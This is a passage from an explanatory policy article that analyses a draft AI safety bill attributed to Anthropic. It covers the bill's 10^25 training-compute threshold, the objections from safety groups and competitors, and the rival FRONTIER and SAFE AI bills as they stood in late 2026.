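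The disclosure is also a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN called it "really bad news" for them, because training a leading model in secret takes less hardware than expected. Nesov's revised figure implies that 25,000 H100s could train one in about three months, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Nesov replied that how bad the news is depends on how much compute the truly dangerous abilities need, which might still be more than 10^26 operations.

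Anthropic gave no compute totals for individual models and did not specify how many models "most" means. It also gave no lower bound on their compute, so a 10^25 threshold might miss some of them too. The accounting method also matters, because counting synthetic data could push a model at 9 × 10^25 over the state threshold. Nesov speculates that one of the Opus models learned partly from the larger Mythos. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this is true, but if it is, the distillation clause that New York deleted in March might have covered the Opus model.

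Even a threshold of 10^25 would not cover models of this strength for long. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a model trained with 7.3 × 10^25 operations using only 10^25 in about 22 months. At the sixfold rate, this would take about 13 months.

### Who gains from which number

Anthropic says a threshold of 10^25 would cover many of its models that state law now doesn't. A rival whose models all exceed 10^26 would have no additional models to report on. The change would therefore burden Anthropic more than that rival, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic chose the number to hurt competitors. But OpenAI and Google don't publish their training compute totals either, so nobody can check whether they train less efficiently. The extra burden may also be small, since Anthropic already publishes risk reports voluntarily.

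Huxiu interprets the proposal as a commercial strategy. Established companies already have safety teams and testing procedures, while a newcomer that crosses the line has to build them. Federal rules would also reduce political uncertainty for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. Huxiu traces one clause, which would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, to the company's earlier fight with the Pentagon. These motives are plausible, but they explain the limits on government power better than they explain 10^25, because a company that only wanted less regulation could have kept the line at 10^26.

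Sacks also has an interest, because his firm, Craft Ventures, invests in start-ups. That doesn't make him wrong, but it may explain why he discusses the compute figure without mentioning the conditions that protect most start-ups.

The change would affect developers of open models differently. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is above only the lower line, while DeepSeek's V3, the example that critics of size-based rules cite most often, is below both. An order blocking the use of any open model would have to come before its release, because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

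Most safety groups objected to parts of the draft other than the 10^25 threshold. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects their objections. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators, who would need no licence, to compete by offering the least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that a court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. A model covered by the law at 10^25 could therefore still be harder to block than it is today.

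Hashim's complaint about the bill's rigidity is more relevant to the compute threshold. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the bill would override state frontier laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a federal regime that replaces state laws should at least be able to evolve. If the compute threshold is also fixed, Congress would have to pass a new law each time better algorithms made it obsolete.

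### The bills in December 2026

Anthropic's text remains a discussion draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough". The company made no similar promise about 10^25.

The main competitor is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill sets a federal floor and adds recursive self-improvement to its list of catastrophic risks. A floor would normally let states keep stricter rules, so California could lower its own threshold whatever Congress chose. Three other representatives also announced a SAFE AI Act on 19 November.

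Hashim and colleagues thought Congress was unlikely to act within months and expected more from the states. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the November recommendations. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by the start of January.
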